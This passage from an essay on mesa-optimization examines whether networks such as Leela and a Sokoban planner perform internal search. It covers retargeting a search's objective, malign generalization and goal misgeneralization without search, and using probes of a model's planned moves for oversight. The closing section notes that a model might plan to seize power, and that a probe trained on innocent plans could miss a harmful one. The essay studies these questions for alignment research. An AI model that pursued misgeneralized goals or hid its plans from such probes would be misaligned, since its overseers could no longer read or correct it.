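| Greedy rollout | Legal moves, but only one line | None: it extends one line without comparing it with others | By likelihood, perhaps adjusted by the value at the end of the line | Not needed to produce the line | No |
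| Verification of one proposal | The proposal and a default | Minimal: it examines one option | Yes, against a threshold | Possible, in whatever evaluates the end of the line | Borderline |
| Sequential tree search | Several first moves and their lines | Yes | Yes, and it keeps the best result | Possible, but not guaranteed | Only if the objective is explicit |

In pattern recognition, the search took place during training, which tried many settings of the weights and kept those that produced good moves. The finished network can benefit from that search without repeating any of it.

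A network that runs a greedy rollout evaluates only one plan, even if the end of the line feeds back into the first move's score. Picking the likeliest of perhaps 30 moves at each step might look like a small search, but likelihood measures how often strong play continues with a given move, and the network can learn that as a classifier learns labels.

Verification is harder to classify. It predicts a move's outcome, scores it and uses the score to accept or reject the move, which is most of what makes an optimizer worrying. If its standard for a good outcome were wrong, it would reject good moves and accept bad ones, though it could only veto a move that the first guess had already chosen. A strict reading of the definition excludes verification, because checking one option is hardly searching through a space, but that doesn't make it harmless.

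Sequential tree search and the parallel search discussed earlier both have options, a search and scores, since the definition doesn't depend on the order in which a network examines its options. The open question for both is what produces the scores.

### An objective that someone could replace

Jenner thinks Leela could search without representing the objective of winning anywhere in its network. Any search it performs would be specific to chess and would probably rely on many rules of thumb. For example, one part might favour lines that expose the enemy king, while another favours lines that win a queen. Training would have kept both preferences because they tend to lead to wins, but no single part would represent winning.

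This matters to Jenner because the usual safety reasons for studying learned search concern a compact objective that someone could in principle find and replace. The team did not look for such an objective in Leela, and Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that Leela has one.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposed aligning an AI by replacing the objective of its internal search. The proposal assumes that the AI contains a general search process that can work towards different goals, and that its internal concepts correspond to ones people can recognise. Researchers would find the AI's concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. It would remove the inner alignment problem, because people would set the internal objective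 directly, but they would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

The worked example shows how much retargeting could change under each reading. Suppose someone reverses the objective, so that the network now plays to lose. Every value changes sign. In Position One, a is now worth −0.9, b −0.1 and c +0.4. In Position Two, a is now worth +0.4, b −0.1 and c −0.9. For simplicity, the lines stay the same.

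| Method | Move in Position One | Move in Position Two | Average on the new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rollout | a (−0.9) | a (+0.4) | −0.25 |
| Verification, threshold 0 | b (−0.1) | a (+0.4) | 0.15 |
| Tree search, all three lines | c (+0.4) | a (+0.4) | 0.4 |
| Tree search, time for two lines | b (−0.1) | a (+0.4) | 0.15 |

The greedy rollout and the pattern recogniser play as before, because the rollout never used the values and the recogniser has none to reverse. Verification changes its move in both positions, but it can only accept or reject move a. The full tree search finds the best move for the new objective in both, but with time for only two lines it does no better than verification. It examines a and b because the first guess ranks them highest, and the first guess still reflects what was likely when the objective was to win.

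Commenters on Wentworth's post raised the same difficulty. One argued that an AI cannot consider 10^100 plans with 10^15 operations, so it might generate ten plans and pick the best. Most of its skill would then lie in generating the ten, so changing the final criterion might achieve little. Another argued that if someone retargeted Stockfish to own as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its rules for spotting winning moves would no longer speed up the search, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

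Wentworth replied that a general search process can produce its own shortcuts. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide, and the same method works for any other destination in that maze. Such shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. This answer is reasonable for a system that has learned to pursue many goals, but less convincing for Leela, which was trained on only one. Nothing in that training required Leela's knowledge of chess to be kept separate from its preference for winning.

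Leela's finished value estimate cannot serve as an explicit objective that guides the choice of move in the same pass, because the value and move outputs both come at the end of the pass. An earlier layer might contain a similar estimate that does guide the choice, but researchers have yet to show this.

The steering experiment by Sandmann and colleagues comes a little closer. They made Leela less cautious by adding the same vector in every puzzle, much as a programmer might change one term in Shannon's formula. But the vector may have favoured sharp moves directly, without changing how the network judged the end of any line.

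### The claim about the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues say their Sokoban network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They contrast it with earlier work by von Oswald and colleagues, who argued that transformers can fit a linear regression to the examples in their input. Such a transformer may be optimizing something internally, but it does not act to achieve a goal.

They base their case on the network's planning process and on what they describe as its learned value function. They list four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which states follow from which actions, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function that picks the final plan. They argue that parts of the network correspond to each. For instance, the weights that extend a route encode where a push will move a box, and the strength of a route's activation serves as the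 route's value.

This value leaves out the training penalty of 0.1 points per step, which lowers the score for taking a longer route to the same target. In the experiment described earlier, the network chose the longer of two unfinished routes, and the six extra pushes would have lowered its score by at least 0.6 points. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the difference as benign.

The missing penalty does not necessarily mean that the network has a different objective, because short routes still usually connect first. Breadth-first search also finds a shortest route without comparing lengths. The experiment fits two descriptions. The network may have an objective that ignores length, so that any route to the target is acceptable, and a procedure that usually finds short ones. Or its objective may favour short routes, and the researchers caused it to err by placing unfinished routes in its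 memory.

The network may take length into account in its separate value output, which predicts future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. But the value output cannot be a mesa-objective, because a mesa-objective has to be what the network uses to choose, and this output comes after the layers that settle the route and does not feed back into them.

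Whether the network's objective is explicit depends on how compact an explicit objective has to be. Researchers can read from a single channel how strongly the network favours a particular push, but the rule that produces these scores is spread over the many weights that connect targets, obstacles and neighbouring squares. Activating the target channels on another square might make the network push a box there, but this would be more like adding a target to the board than giving the network a new goal. Making it keep boxes away from targets would probably require changing many of those weights.

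Taufeeque and colleagues also describe a mesa-optimizer more loosely than the 2019 paper does, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Their network fits that description well. Under the 2019 definition, the case for calling it a mesa-optimizer is stronger than the case for Leela, because researchers have seen competing routes inside it and traced how it selects one. That case still depends on accepting a rough, local score as a measure of the objective, and a rule scattered across the weights as an explicit representation of that objective.

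### Harmful goals without search

Hubinger and colleagues are interested in search because they expect a system that searches to pursue a coherent objective, including in situations it has never met. In a footnote, they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Malign generalization without internal search* that internal search is not necessary for malign generalization. His example is a program that lands a spacecraft on the moon. A landing pad is any piece of ground between two flags, but in training every pad is also red. The program learns a few fixed rules: if red ground is to the left, fire the thrusters one way, and if it is directly below, fire them equally. It never compares plans. If it later meets a blue pad and a red crater, it will steer competently into the crater.

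This is the same failure as in the maze with red doors, but without any search. Barnett calls it malign generalization, a broader term for harmful behaviour in new situations, whatever the internal cause. Research on goal misgeneralization covers similar failures, in which a system keeps its abilities outside training but pursues the wrong goal. In one example, a small feed-forward network trained on a game with keys and chests learns to go to the nearest key, as if keys were the goal, though it performs no explicit search.

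A lunar lander with three rules is not very dangerous, but Barnett thinks the same design could become highly capable. The rules could call complex subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or finds the fastest route to Paris. Some of the subroutines might search internally, but the harmful behaviour could still come from the rules that decide when to use them.

Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that such a system would still be optimizing, with an objective that switches between cases. The switching rules would be fairly easy to interpret, and most of the difficult work would happen in the searches. Barnett objected that an objective full of special cases explains no more than the program's own code. Hubinger was more concerned about systems whose objectives change through their own optimization, as human goals seem to. Hubinger also thought that abilities robust enough to pose a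 serious risk probably require optimization, but was quite uncertain.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization, and the 2019 definition covers only selection. Selection means examining options and choosing among them, as a search does. Control means steering towards a result while acting, as a thermostat does when it heats a cold room. A controller need not represent what it is aiming for, so an observer may have to infer its goal from its behaviour. In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained networks, calling the two kinds mesa-search and mesa-control. Controllers that don't plan with a model of the world seem less worrying, but Demski thought that networks that can keep learning after training has fixed their weights might be an important exception.

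The main argument for still caring about search is that it makes a system more competent in new situations. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* argues that a system with useful superhuman abilities must model why actions lead to particular outcomes and choose actions because of those outcomes, since it could not otherwise overcome new obstacles.

Suppose that in every chess game used for training, the player who won a rook went on to win the game. A pattern recogniser and a tree search could both learn to pursue rooks instead of victory, and both would take a rook even when doing so allowed checkmate. The tree search would pursue this misplaced goal more effectively, because it could find new ways to win a rook in unfamiliar positions where the pattern recogniser would often fail.

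Gillen's argument does not require a system to compare several plans. A system that verifies a single plan also chooses because of a predicted outcome. If Gillen is right, evidence that Leela's future line affects its choice could matter for safety even if Leela never compares two lines.

Recent work has not settled whether search is the right focus. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) call it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal, even though they appear to reason. *Giving AIs safe motivations* focuses on generalization instead, and describes the most fundamental problem as getting AIs to avoid catastrophically dangerous behaviour when there is no room for mistakes. That problem would arise whether a system searches or follows learned rules.

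### Reading a future line for oversight

Reading an AI's future line may require much less than retargeting, for which researchers would have to find and understand its whole search process. A commenter on Jenner's blog post suggested that if the Leela methods worked on AIs that plan in the real world, people could see which future actions explain an AI's present one. They might then discover that it was planning to seize power, whether or not it had an explicit objective. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might be less crucial for safety than the post had implied.

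Jenner had several reservations about applying the idea. Some were about the original study, which used a narrow set of puzzles, even though much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. Chess also has clearly defined states and moves, so researchers know what to look for inside the network. A model of the real world would probably be much messier.

Researchers knew the right line for each puzzle in advance. With an AI acting in the real world, they might not have a single example where they knew for certain why it acted. A probe trained on innocent plans could also miss a harmful one that the AI represents differently.

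Even an accurate probe could mislead an overseer. An overseer who treated the line in a forgotten puzzle as Leela's plan would predict the wrong move. In a system that searches, the line might belong to an option the system is about to reject. An overseer would therefore have to check that the line affects the action the AI takes.

Even if we know the next few moves, we also can't be sure what goal is behind them. Jenner gave the example of whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing some other objective that usually goes along with winning. The team's results could not answer that question, but Jenner was reasonably optimistic that much more work on Leela could.
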